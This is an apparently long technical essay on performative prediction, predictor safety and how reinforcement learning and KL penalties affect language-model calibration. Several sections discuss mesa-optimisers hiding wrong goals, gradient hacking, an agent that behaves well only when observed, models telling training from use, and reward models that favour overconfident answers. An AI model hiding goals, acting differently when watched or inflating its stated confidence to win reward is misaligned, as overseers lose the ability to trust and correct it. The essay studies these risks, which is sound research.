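An auditor who only compares a forecaster's predictions with the outcomes may not be able to tell that the forecaster influenced those outcomes. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that shape the data and whose predictions are computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes.

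In some cases, no correct forecast exists, so the ideal predictor's "correct distribution" is undefined. Suppose a regulator rescues any bank whose published risk of a run is 50% or more, and the probability of a run is 10% with a rescue and 80% without one. Any forecast below 50% makes the true probability 80%, and any other forecast makes it 10%. A fixed point, meaning a forecast that is still correct after people respond to it, is guaranteed only when the true probability changes continuously with the forecast. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that discontinuous responses are common in practice, because decision-makers often act when a prediction crosses a threshold.

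### What a fixed dataset protects against

Ordinary pretraining never rewards influence because its text is fixed in advance, so $f'(p)=0$ and only the accuracy term remains. Perdomo and colleagues (2020) generalise this point in *Performative Prediction*. They call a model performatively optimal if no other model has a lower loss when each is scored on the data it brings about. They call a model performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that the first model brings about. The two can differ, but they coincide when the data do not depend on the model, as in pretraining.

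A commenter on *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a forum post about how far language models look ahead, gives an example with Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the two before it. The ninth is 34 and the tenth is 55. Suppose a model must write the tenth and then the eleventh, and the second calculation is hard for it. It could write the tenth as 55.0000000000034, then add the hidden 34 to 55 to get 89. Training on fixed text would not teach this trick, because the model's input for the second prediction is the true text, "55", whatever it predicted first. The extra digits would only increase the loss on the first prediction.

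*How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls this property of the training consequence-blindness. It should remove the usual reasons for a model to gather resources or avoid shutdown, but it can also make the model miscalibrated. A model trained on records in which 30% of similar banks suffered runs will forecast 30%, and once that forecast is published, the true figure will be 25%. According to the post, the safety is worth the miscalibration in such cases. porby's ideal predictor is supposed to be both free of systematic error and indifferent to consequences, but these two properties can conflict in reflective cases.

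porby tries to say what an ideal predictor would do there. In *One path to coherence*, he suggests that it would output the distribution it would give if it knew that the outcome depended on some predictor's forecast, but not that the predictor was itself. He calls this distribution "minimally collapsed". He does not claim that training leads to it, and he would rather constrain reflective predictions directly. In *Using predictors in corrigible systems*, he asks whether trillions of generated examples that settle on a simple and harmless fixed point would teach a model to do the same elsewhere. The alternative is to keep predictors away from reflective subjects altogether, perhaps by confining them to areas such as mathematical proof, and he admits that this would be a heavy sacrifice.

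Online training, in which new data arrive while the model is in use, removes the protection in stages. Suppose the newspaper retrains its model after every large batch of banks. Each round treats the latest outcomes as fixed, so the next forecast is the last observed frequency. A first forecast of 40% leads to 37%, then 34%, then 29%, and eventually to 5%, while a first forecast of 60% leads to 95%. No round uses the influence term, and the first forecast alone determines whether the depositors end up calm or in a panic. Oesterheld and colleagues regard this as safer than rewarding the best score, because the forecasts become honest and no process selects the fixed point for a purpose. But this doesn't guarantee a good result. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs problems in which the only stable model has the worst possible loss once its influence is counted, and in some of them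 ordinary retraining leads straight to that model.

The protection ends completely when training credits a forecast with the outcome it caused. This happens if developers apply reinforcement learning to scores from live use, or run many versions of a model and keep the one with the best live record. A version that forecasts 2% will then beat a version that forecasts 5%. Developers may have a commercial reason to train this way. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, those who deploy a predictive model usually want the lowest loss measured after the model has influenced outcomes, and part of the literature treats stability as a more convenient substitute.

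There is an older dispute over whether a model could drift into self-fulfilling forecasts without any such reward. Abram Demski's "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" (2019) is a story about an imaginary general-purpose forecasting machine that might do so. John Maxwell replied in "The Dualist Predict-O-Matic" (2019) that the machine would by default represent itself as one more object in the world, and would have no special reason to look for forecasts that come true because it made them. One commenter objected that training favours simple models, and that a network that already contains the machinery for making predictions would not need a second copy to represent itself, so it might well end up identifying with the object in its model of the world. Another commenter argued that training selects for finding fixed points if the model's predictions affect the data used to evaluate it, but probably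 does not if developers train the model on unaffected data and then freeze it.

Demski himself thought the distinction was blurry. He imagined a person who often asks the machine what he will do next and tends to do whatever it predicts. The person's behaviour becomes more regular, and the machine learns the pattern, especially which predictions work best as suggestions. This makes the behaviour more regular still, until the two reach a fixed point that nobody set out to find.

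More and more pretraining text comes from earlier language models. A model cannot change its own training set, but the set may describe systems so similar to it that it is in effect learning to predict itself. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* also reports that larger models often become aware that they are generating text rather than predicting an existing document, because generated text drifts away from human writing. One reader doubted this and asked for a reproducible demonstration. Another said they had seen the same thing but were not allowed to share the outputs. This evidence is thin, but if the report is right, a model could tell training from use from its input.

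### Inputs unlike the training data

Predictive loss is an average over the training text, so it doesn't measure behaviour on inputs that never occur there. Two different programs inside a network can therefore have the same loss. For example, one might always report the probability of the next token, while the other picks outputs that minimise its total loss over the rest of the text, including through their effect on later tokens. The training text is fixed, so the second program's outputs can't change later tokens. It too does best by reporting the correct probabilities, and the training data can't distinguish the two programs. But when the model generates text, each token it outputs becomes part of its input, and the second program would steer towards text that is easy to predict.

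Pretraining penalises steering, but this program would not steer during pretraining if it could tell when its outputs feed back into its input. If it wrongly assumed that they did, it would distort its predictions, and training would correct it.

The second program would be a mesa-optimiser, a possibility porby takes seriously. *Implied “utilities” of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow* gives the most plausible story he could find for how a dangerous one might arise. Part of the network does a job for which it gets only sparse and distant feedback, much like an agent in traditional reinforcement learning. It learns a wrong goal and learns to act for later ends. Training keeps it because it does its job well. As it becomes more capable, it performs well on more kinds of text so that the network will also rely on it for unfamiliar inputs, where it can pursue its goal.

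He thinks this path is "hard and unnatural" because it needs several things at once:

- The mesa-optimiser has to outperform every alternative that fits the predictive loss more closely.
- The network has to have enough room for planning that extends beyond a single prediction.
- The mesa-optimiser has to acquire its wrong goal early and already be capable enough to know that it must hide it.
- The added complexity has to be small enough for training to stumble on it.

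The first requirement is easier to meet than it looks. Internal search is no obstacle, since porby considers some form of it virtually inevitable. The program that minimises its total loss also needs no advantage on the training data, because it does as well there as the honest program. Simplicity then has to decide between them. It probably favours the honest program, which does not have to work out the consequences of its outputs, but this is a guess about how training behaves and does not follow from the loss.

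Some evidence bears on the second requirement. Researchers who traced how language models recall facts found that a model retrieves information about a noun as soon as the noun appears. After "The Eiffel Tower", it begins to retrieve the tower's location, although the next word is almost certainly "is". *How LLMs are and are not myopic* also describes informal experiments at the company Conjecture, which trained four ordinary transformers and four modified ones, with between 117 million and 1.5 billion parameters. The modification stopped training from adjusting earlier computations to improve predictions of later tokens. It did little harm to the smallest model and more to larger ones. The post gives no figures and warns against treating the result as strong evidence. The result suggests that spreading work over several tokens becomes more useful as models grow, so there is room for computation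 that serves later predictions. However, preparing to predict later text accurately is very different from having a goal in the world.

porby's third requirement is his best argument against goals that distort predictions. An immature mesa-optimiser with such a goal would reveal it somewhere in trillions of tokens, long before it was clever enough to hide, and training would weaken it. But a goal that makes no difference on the training text does not have to be hidden. It could arise by accident, as one of many ways to extend a pattern beyond the data.

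Most of those ways may be harmless. porby expects a predictor to produce nonsense on unfamiliar inputs rather than coherently pursue a goal. In his thought experiment, an agent trained by reinforcement learning behaves well whenever someone observes it and badly otherwise, and developers train a fresh predictor only on the observed behaviour. The predictor will very likely fail to reproduce the bad behaviour because nothing in its data specifies it, so the same gap that could let a hidden goal survive in one model would here keep the goal from passing to another.

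How training fills such gaps is an empirical question, and porby proposed experiments to study it. One would give a model strong goals through reinforcement learning, then switch to pure prediction and see whether the goals fade. Another would compare ordinary transformers with designs that can repeat a computation as often as needed, which gives them more room for internal search. A third would look for any instance of gradient hacking, in which a process inside a network manipulates the updates training makes to that network. He wrote of his reasons for optimism that "being wrong about any of this would be important."

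### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that a model trained on human writing need not end up roughly as clever as the people who wrote it, or think as they do. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its two factors. Whoever made the list only had to multiply, but a model that reads from left to right sees the product first and has to factor it. For 100-digit primes there are roughly $4\times10^{97}$ candidates, so a model that cannot factor the product has a loss of about 225 nats on the first prime, while a model that can has a loss of less than 1. Predictive loss therefore keeps rewarding ability far beyond that of the author, even though no existing method would let a language model factor such products and Yudkowsky does not expect GPT to manage it.

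Ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write. Predicting the results section of a scientific paper well would take knowledge that the researchers lacked until they ran the experiment. An essay may have taken days to write, but the model has to predict each word in a fixed number of steps. Making a mistake is much easier than knowing someone well enough to predict which mistake he will make. A person can invent a string of nonsense words without effort. A model that gave the next one a probability of 20% instead of one in 50,000 would reduce its loss on that word by 9.2 nats, but it would have to know an extraordinary amount about him. Yudkowsky compares such a system to an actress who plays a fool convincingly without being one.

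Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is harder than being a human, so it would be surprising if GPT models came to think as humans do. Several readers accepted the premise but disputed the conclusion. One pointed out that a task's difficulty depends on the standard set. Predicting internet text almost perfectly is harder than being a person, but so is doing most things people attempt, including chess, almost perfectly. Another objected that the title describes what the models are, while the argument concerns only what they are trained to do. Yudkowsky himself endorsed a narrower reading, that the prediction task keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human ability.

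He is right on that reading, but the point does not settle whether a predictor has goals. The essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* adds that human brains learn by predicting the next piece of sense data. If the training objective fixed the nature of the result, people would be mere predictors too. This argument counts against both dismissing language models as "just" next-token predictors and calling them safe for that reason.

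porby never relied on a ceiling at human ability, since he wants predictors precisely for their capability. Yudkowsky's argument does more damage to the idea that a model which sounds human must work like one, and it makes mesa-optimisers more likely. To predict a chess master's move, a model has to consider the opponent's replies. To predict the solution to a problem that nobody has yet solved, it would probably have to search for one. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* reports that many researchers expect the machinery for such work to look beyond the next token by its nature. In porby's terms the search could still serve a prediction and nothing else, but then predictive training has to build very powerful planning machinery and also keep it confined to that job.

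### Text that another AI might have written

Even a perfect predictor with no aims of its own can be dangerous if the most likely author of the requested text is not human. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) studies how people might get useful work from a strong predictor by conditioning it, or giving it an input that implies the desired text exists. If someone asked for a paper from 2040 that solves a major problem in AI safety, the predictor would have to estimate who wrote it.

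The chess example in porby's case for predictors shows what can go wrong. There, strong moves raised the probability that the player was a master. Suppose now that a predictor gives a 95% chance that humans wrote a certain kind of paper and a 5% chance that a malign superintelligent AI did. The request is for a competent review of known results, a standard that one human paper in ten would meet and one AI paper in two. The probability that the requested text comes from the AI is

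$$\frac{0.05\times0.5}{0.05\times0.5+0.95\times0.1}\approx 21\%.$$

If the request is for a complete solution, which would appear in one in a thousand human papers and one in ten AI papers, the same calculation gives an 84% chance that an AI wrote the paper. These figures are invented, but more ambitious requests generally make an AI author more likely. Hubinger and colleagues describe a trade-off in which asking more of a predictive model means conditioning on something less likely, and each step adds to the risk that the model simulates something dangerous. A malign AI would write its paper to serve its own ends, perhaps with a flaw that no human reader could find, and the predictor would reproduce it faithfully. Better calibration makes this worse because it helps the predictor identify the likely author more reliably.

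One remedy is to describe a world in which the AI does not exist. Oesterheld and colleagues note that most earlier work on AI systems that only answer questions handled self-fulfilling forecasts similarly, by having the system predict counterfactual worlds it cannot influence. But a world that contains a brilliant solution and no advanced AI may be improbable, and a predictor will infer the most likely explanation of its input. Marks (2024), in *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations*, relays the worry that the most likely explanation of a very improbable world may include a superintelligence that intervened to create it.

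Modest requests are safer, and Hubinger and colleagues do not regard the approach as hopeless. If the predictor puts the probability that a malign superintelligence already exists well below 50%, conditioning on a good outcome can do much better than hoping for one. That advantage shrinks as capable AI systems become more common, because the predictor should then assign a higher probability to one of them having written the text. If the likely author is a system much like the predictor, the predictor also has to predict something like itself, and the training data may not determine what such an author would write.

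Marks argues that it may be impossible to prove, by inspecting a simulation's design, that every agent in it shares human preferences. He proposes checking a simulation before anyone relies on it by running simplified, partial or very short versions and extrapolating from how they behave. He says this offers only informal guarantees, and it depends on the simple simulation resembling the complex one in the respects that matter.

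## The case that maximising reward damages calibration by design

The arguments so far concern models that learn only to predict. Most models that people use also go through reinforcement learning, which replaces predictive loss with a reward to maximise. Some researchers think this replacement alone can explain why fine-tuned models lose calibration. On their account, a model can lose calibration even if the data is good and the developers make no mistakes, because keeping its probabilities accurate earns it no extra reward.

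### A question with two possible answers

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and everything the model has learned gives A a 60% chance of being right and B a 40% chance. Let $p$ be the probability that the model outputs A. If the training text answers such questions correctly, A follows 60% of the time, and the expected log loss is lowest at $p=0.6$. In reinforcement learning, the model outputs an answer and gets 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Its expected reward is

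$$R(p)=0.6\,p+0.4\,(1-p)=0.4+0.2\,p.$$

Expected reward rises linearly with $p$, the probability of saying A, and is highest at $p=1$. The same is true under the improper scoring rule that scores a forecaster by the probability placed on the actual outcome. If A is correct 60% of the time, always saying A gives an average reward of 0.60, compared with 0.52 for saying it 60% of the time.

If the model computes $p$ from one adjustable score for each answer, gradient training changes the log-odds of A, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, at a rate of $2(0.6-p)$ with predictive loss and $0.4\,p(1-p)$ with reward.

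| Probability of A | Push from predictive loss | Push from reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +0.20 | +0.100 |
| 60% | 0 | +0.096 |
| 90% | −0.60 | +0.036 |
| 99% | −0.78 | +0.004 |

Predictive loss pushes the probability back as soon as it passes 60%. The push from reward weakens near certainty but never changes direction.

On many questions of this kind, a model that always says A has a token confidence of 100% and an accuracy of 60%, so its ECE is 0.40. Its answers are still better than those sampled from the calibrated model, which were right only 52% of the time. The operators could have had the same improvement without reinforcement learning by always taking the calibrated model's most probable token, and they could still have read the 60% probability of A from its output.

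### Distribution collapse

With more than two answers, the expected reward is $\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)$, where $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ and $r(y)$ is that answer's expected reward. This is an average of the answers' rewards, so it is highest only when all the probability is on the best answer, or on several that tie for best. Reward maximisation without a penalty therefore leads to distribution collapse, even when the best answer is probably wrong. If one of ten answers has an 11% chance of being right and the other nine have just under 10% each, the optimal model gives the first answer 100% probability and is wrong 89% of the time.

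Researchers often blame collapse on too little exploration or too weak a penalty. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that it comes from the objective itself. For gradient ascent on expected reward, they derive

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ and $a_i$ is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the average reward the model currently earns. Each answer's probability multiplies its own update. A model that gives an answer often gets more chances to have it reinforced, so a common answer with a positive advantage grows faster than a rare one of the same quality.

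The equation supports their conclusion, but the effect is weaker than they claim. They describe an exponential divergence, but in the A/B example the odds of A eventually grow only in proportion to training time. They also say that collapse occurs even if all rewards are equal, but then every advantage is zero and the equation predicts no change. The effect does appear when two equally good answers compete with a worse one. Suppose two wordings of the right answer have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and a wrong answer has 0.2. The average reward is 0.8, each right wording has an advantage of 0.2, and their update terms are 0.10 and 0.06. The more probable wording therefore increases its lead, even though both earn the same reward.

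Sinha and colleagues tested this on a two-dimensional grid with four symmetrical regions of high reward. They used GRPO, a common algorithm that samples a group of outputs and rewards each one relative to the group's average. The trained model put most of its probability on one region, even though the training included a bonus for variety. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, with a KL penalty, the optimum gives some probability to every answer to which the starting model gave any. Sinha and colleagues, however, regard such a penalty as merely opposing the pressure towards collapse.

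### Saying an answer and believing it

A base model's probability of outputting A is its estimate that A comes next, but after reward maximisation it is how often the model chooses A. Choosing A every time doesn't imply certainty, since a quiz contestant who thinks A has a 60% chance of being right will also choose it every time. Comparing that frequency with the model's accuracy may therefore reveal little about what the model has learned.

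OpenAI's report on GPT-4 shows that the base model's probabilities for the options in a multiple-choice test were well calibrated, and that reinforcement learning made them less so. In an online forum discussion of the report, one commenter argued that this was roughly what users should want. If a model gives A an 80% chance of being right and B a 20% chance, it should say "A" every time, or better still "probably A", rather than "B" in one conversation out of five. On this view, a model that must choose between "yes" and "no" is not lying when it always gives the likelier answer. Another reader thought OpenAI had asked GPT-4 to state its confidence and that the model had exaggerated to please its raters, but the report's calibration graph almost certainly shows token probabilities.

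Another reader replied that it was still curious that RLHF does not seem to act as a proper scoring rule on factual questions, and that it would probably be better if it did. Training would then directly reward calibrated token probabilities, which this reader thought useful even if one could recover the model's estimates another way. The first commenter agreed that RLHF is probably not a proper scoring rule, but thought this had nothing to do with the graph. According to another comment, the fine-tuned model was much better calibrated between 10% and 40% than between 60% and 90%. The simple account does not explain this difference. Complete collapse would have left hardly any answers in either range, so GPT-4's training presumably stopped well short of it.

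Partial collapse can preserve a good deal of information. Suppose the model gives its preferred answer to a second question a 95% chance. The gap in expected reward between the two answers is now 0.9 instead of 0.2, so the push towards certainty is stronger. If the model starts out calibrated on both questions and training follows the equation above, then by the time it answers A 97% of the time on the first question, it gives its preferred answer 99.5% of the time on the second. The two figures are far too close together but still in the right order. The model that Damani and colleagues trained on a right-or-wrong reward fits this pattern, since its token probabilities were badly calibrated but still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well.

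There is even an argument that a helpful model has to lose one kind of calibration. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, study facts that follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of obscure people. The share of these facts that appear exactly once in the training text indicates how many do not appear at all. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because it has to spread its probability over dates it has no way of choosing between. The lower bound on errors has the form

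$$\text{error rate}\;\ge\;\text{share of facts seen once}\;-\;\delta\;-\;\text{small terms},$$

where $\delta$ measures miscalibration. It compares how much probability the model and the training text each give to the statements that the model rates as likely. A model can escape the bound by answering "I don't know", but then $\delta$ must be large. The peer-reviewed version of the paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, concludes that aligned models "should be poorly calibrated". This refers to calibration as a predictor of text. A model that admits it does not know a birthday predicts obituaries badly, but it gives an accurate account of its own knowledge.

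Poor token calibration would matter less if the model reported its uncertainty in words. Whether it learns to do so depends on the reward, and there is evidence that common rewards give higher scores to confident reports than to honest ones.

### Reward models that prefer confident answers

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) used prompts that each came with a better ("chosen") and a worse ("rejected") answer. They added an instruction to state confidence from 0 to 10, then made two versions of each answer, one with a random high confidence score (7 to 10) and one with a random low score (0 to 3). The two versions were otherwise identical, so any preference between them had to come from the score. They tested ArmoRM, a reward model for RLHF, and Tülu 2 DPO, a language model whose DPO training implicitly defines a reward.

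| Comparison | ArmoRM | Tülu 2 DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen against rejected answer, no confidence given | 2,737 to 231 | 2,240 to 745 |
| Same chosen answer, high against low confidence | 2,884 to 89 | 1,780 to 1,205 |
| Same rejected answer, high against low confidence | 2,598 to 374 | 1,755 to 1,222 |
| Confident rejected answer against unconfident chosen one | 1,754 to 1,198 | 1,063 to 1,922 |

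ArmoRM gave the confident version of a bad answer the higher reward 87% of the time. It usually even ranked a confident bad answer above an unconfident good one. The bias in Tülu 2 DPO was much weaker. A language model trained with ArmoRM could raise its reward by claiming high confidence in everything. However, as Leng and colleagues note, the data used to train reward models generally contain no confidence scores, so the test shows how these models respond to an unfamiliar format. It doesn't show that human raters had the same bias.

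Leng and colleagues then tried to correct the reward in two ways. Both modify PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the algorithm that developers typically use in RLHF to adjust the language model. In the first, PPO-M, they trained the reward model further on answers with scores attached. This taught it to prefer the high score on a chosen answer and the low score on a rejected one. A reward model that had preferred confident bad answers by 2,785 to 177 now preferred unconfident ones by 1,855 to 1,127. The second method, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts the reward afterwards:

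$$r=\hat r+2\,(\hat r-\bar r)\,(s-0.5).$$

Here $\hat r$ is the reward for the answer with the confidence score removed, $\bar r$ is a running average of past rewards, and $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If $\bar r = 1$, an answer with $\hat r = 2$ gets a total reward of 2.8 when the stated confidence is 0.9 and 1.2 when it is 0.1. For an answer with $\hat r = 0$, the totals are −0.8 and +0.8. Higher stated confidence therefore increases the reward only when the answer is better than average.

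The experiments used two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, six datasets and two styles of prompt, which makes 24 comparisons of verbalised confidence. These are the results for Llama3-8B on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, when the model answered without reasoning first:

| Training | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.21 | 0.59 | 72% |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.17 | 0.58 | 76% |
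| PPO with requests for confidence | 0.22 | 0.51 | 77% |
| PPO-M | 0.12 | 0.56 | 77% |
| PPO-C | 0.05 | 0.58 | 77% |

Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO worsened calibration compared with SFT, but PPO had the lower ECE in 13 of their 24 comparisons. The prompts used in ordinary PPO never asked for a confidence score, so a reward model's preference for high scores had little chance to affect training. When a quarter of the single-turn prompts did ask for one, with the same reward model, ECE was higher than after ordinary PPO in 15 of the 24 comparisons. This version is the better test of their explanation and gives it moderate support.

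The two corrections worked more consistently. PPO-M had a lower ECE than ordinary PPO in 23 of the 24 comparisons, and PPO-C did in all 24, with similar accuracy. But in the CommonsenseQA results above, the AUROC was about the same after PPO-C as after ordinary PPO, and slightly lower after PPO-M. The model's stated confidence there came closer to its accuracy but didn't get noticeably better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

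The formula for PPO-C suggests a reason. For a given answer, the reward is linear in the stated confidence. Expected reward is therefore highest at complete confidence if the answer is likely to be even slightly better than average, and at zero confidence if it is likely to be slightly worse. The correction removes the reward for stating high confidence in bad answers, but "six out of ten" is still never the best score to state, even when it is accurate. PPO-M has a similar weakness, because its reward model learns only whether high confidence should be rewarded more than low confidence.

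### Grading that makes guessing pay

RLVR needs no learned reward model, but its usual reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else encourages guessing. Most of the tests developers use to compare models have the same flaw. Kalai and colleagues prove that under such grading, saying "I don't know" is never the best response, whatever the model believes. A guess with any chance of being right has a positive expected score, while an abstention scores zero. Guessing a birthday at random, for example, earns an average of 1/365 of a point. A model that always guesses can therefore be expected to score higher on accuracy than one with the same knowledge that admits when it is unsure.

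They examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit on a rating scale, but it may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented facts. The 2026 version illustrates the result with SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it was wrong more than three-quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

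Kalai and colleagues propose to tell the model that it should answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold $t$, and to subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. With a probability $p$ of being right, the expected score for answering is

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p>t$. For a threshold of 0.5, the penalty is 1 point, and a model that is 60% sure of A expects to gain 0.2 points by answering. For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3 (the 2025 version misprints it as 2), and answering would cost 0.6 points on average, so the model should abstain. The 2026 version points out that giving $t$ points for an abstention and none for an error creates the same incentive.

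That version also tests how grading affects a simple remedy for false answers, in which the model answers each question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. On SimpleQA, this lowered the accuracy of all four models tested. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 71% to 61%, and GPT-5 from 49% to 42%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the remedy. The researchers then added instructions that offered half a point for abstaining, and scored the answers on the equivalent scale, with a penalty of 1 point for errors. The remedy now raised every model's score, from 0.46 to 0.55 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.18 to 0.30 for GPT-5. Without the remedy, the models still answered too often when the instructions offered 0.75 or 0.9 points for abstaining, equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9. All four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had abstained from every question.

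How much this explains about calibration depends on the kind of confidence. The summary of a talk by Vempala, also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describes equal penalties for errors and for "I don't know" as "destroying calibration", and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense draw a similar connection. The proof shows only that this grading removes the reason to abstain. Penalising errors more than abstentions restores that reason but not token calibration. With a threshold of 0.5 in the A/B example, saying A earns 0.2 points on average, saying B earns −0.2 and abstaining earns 0, so the highest-scoring model still says A every time.

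The penalty can produce what the paper calls behavioural calibration, in which the model answers when its chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold and abstains otherwise. An observer could then estimate the model's confidence in an answer by varying the threshold. If the model answers A at 0.5 but abstains at 0.75, its confidence in A is between those two values.

### Objectives that escape the argument

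The argument depends on a reward that rises in a straight line with the probability of an answer, and fairly small changes to the reward can remove that property. Sinha and colleagues propose to divide each reward by the model's current probability of giving that answer. In the A/B example, this changes the update to A's score from $0.2\,p(1-p)$ to

$$0.6-p,$$

which is exactly the update that predictive loss produces, and training comes to rest at 60%. In general, their method aims for probabilities proportional to the rewards. On the grid it recovered all four regions, and its distance from that target was about a tenth of GRPO's. They designed it to preserve variety, and it yields calibrated probabilities here only because the two answers' chances of being right add up to one. It also brings back the original drawback, since a model that samples from those probabilities says B 40% of the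 time.

The A/B example shows that maximising an ordinary reward does nothing to preserve calibration, and that without a penalty the optimum destroys it wherever the model is unsure. It does not show that every fine-tuning objective has this flaw. Supervised fine-tuning keeps predictive loss, which is not linear in the model's probabilities, and a reward can include a proper scoring rule for the confidence that the model states.

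## The case that fine-tuning can preserve a model's predictions

A prompt can change what a base model predicts without any training. If the text opens with "The following is a polite letter from a lawyer", the model predicts polite legal prose, and its probabilities can be as well calibrated for such letters as for other text. Some researchers think fine-tuning can work in the same way, by updating the model's predictions on new information about the text to come. This is called conditioning, and the conditioned model would still be a predictor. Whether a training method conditions the model depends on what the method optimises and on what the new information is.

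### The optimum with a KL penalty

Maximising reward alone leads to distribution collapse, but RLHF usually adds a KL penalty, which moves the optimum. If $r(y)$ is the average reward for answer $y$, developers maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

Because $r(y)=\beta\log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the two sums combine into one:

$$-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}=-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\beta\log Z,$$

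$$\text{where}\quad\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

and $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. $Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only at $\pi=\pi^*$. The optimum is therefore the original distribution multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and normalised.

On the question where A is right 60% of the time and B 40%, the average rewards are 0.6 and 0.4. If the starting model is calibrated, its odds of A are 1.5, and the penalised optimum multiplies them by $e^{0.2/\beta}$. With $\beta=1$ the odds become 1.83, and the probability of A is about 65%. With $\beta=0.1$ they become 11.1, and the probability is about 92%. A strong penalty thus keeps most of the calibration but prevents most of the gain in accuracy. Answers sampled from the starting model are right 52% of the time, which rises to 53% with $\beta=1$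 and 58% with $\beta=0.1$.

### What the reward is evidence for

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret this formula as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence, and the optimum as the posterior. In their example, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With $\beta=1$, the optimum is then the starting model's distribution over texts, given that the text is inoffensive. Under a strict ban on swear words, texts that contain them get zero probability, and all others keep their relative probabilities.

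Korbak and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning. Maximising reward without a penalty makes the model degenerate. Generative Distributional Control, which is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets comparable results by minimising a divergence from a target distribution. They therefore attribute the success of RLHF to the target distribution. They also distinguish choosing a bad target from failing to reach a good one. They concede that their account gives little guidance on settings such as $\beta$. Nor does it explain why average reward in RLHF rises roughly as the square root of the divergence from the starting model.

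A correct Bayesian update can still leave the model miscalibrated about which answer is true. Suppose the starting model gives answer A 60% and the only alternative 40%, and these are also their chances of being right. If the reward for an answer is the logarithm of its chance of being right, with $\beta=1$, the posterior odds of A are $0.6\times0.6$ to $0.4\times0.4$. The tuned model therefore gives A 69%, although A is still right only 60% of the time. The 69% is the probability that the starting model's answer was A, given that its answer was right. The original 60% already included all the model's information about A, and the reward counts that information again. A smaller $\beta$ makes this worse, since going from $\beta=1$ to $\beta=0.1$ has the same effect as replacing one piece of evidence with ten independent ones.

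The update doesn't harm calibration if the reward doesn't depend on which answer is right. Suppose a model gives answer A 60% of the time and B the rest, and is equally likely to be polite with either. A reward for politeness multiplies the probabilities of polite A and polite B by the same factor, so A stays at 60%. In principle, developers could therefore train a model's tone or format without harming its calibration. But human raters seldom judge tone alone, and any preference for answers that seem right brings back the double counting.

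### When the optimum is itself concentrated

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, a paper accepted at the ICLR 2026 conference, accept the formula but deny that it protects variety. For any two answers, it implies

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

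Suppose two answers start out equally likely and differ in reward by 0.1. With $\beta=0.001$, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the answer with the higher reward becomes more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that every answer still keeps some probability, but nobody will ever sample an answer with a probability of $10^{-43}$.

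If two answers earn the same reward, the last term is zero and their ratio stays the same for any $\beta$. A correct solution that the starting model produces 15 times less often than another stays 15 times rarer. GX-Chen and colleagues see this as a defect of the equal rewards in RLVR, and *SAGE* (2026) similarly criticises the neglect of some solutions. But keeping the ratio fixed helps calibration, and it preserved the 60% in the politeness example.

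Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the reward. Developers set a threshold for a good answer and pick as an anchor $z$ the good answer that the starting model finds most likely. Every good answer $y$ then gets the reward

$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\big(\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big).$$

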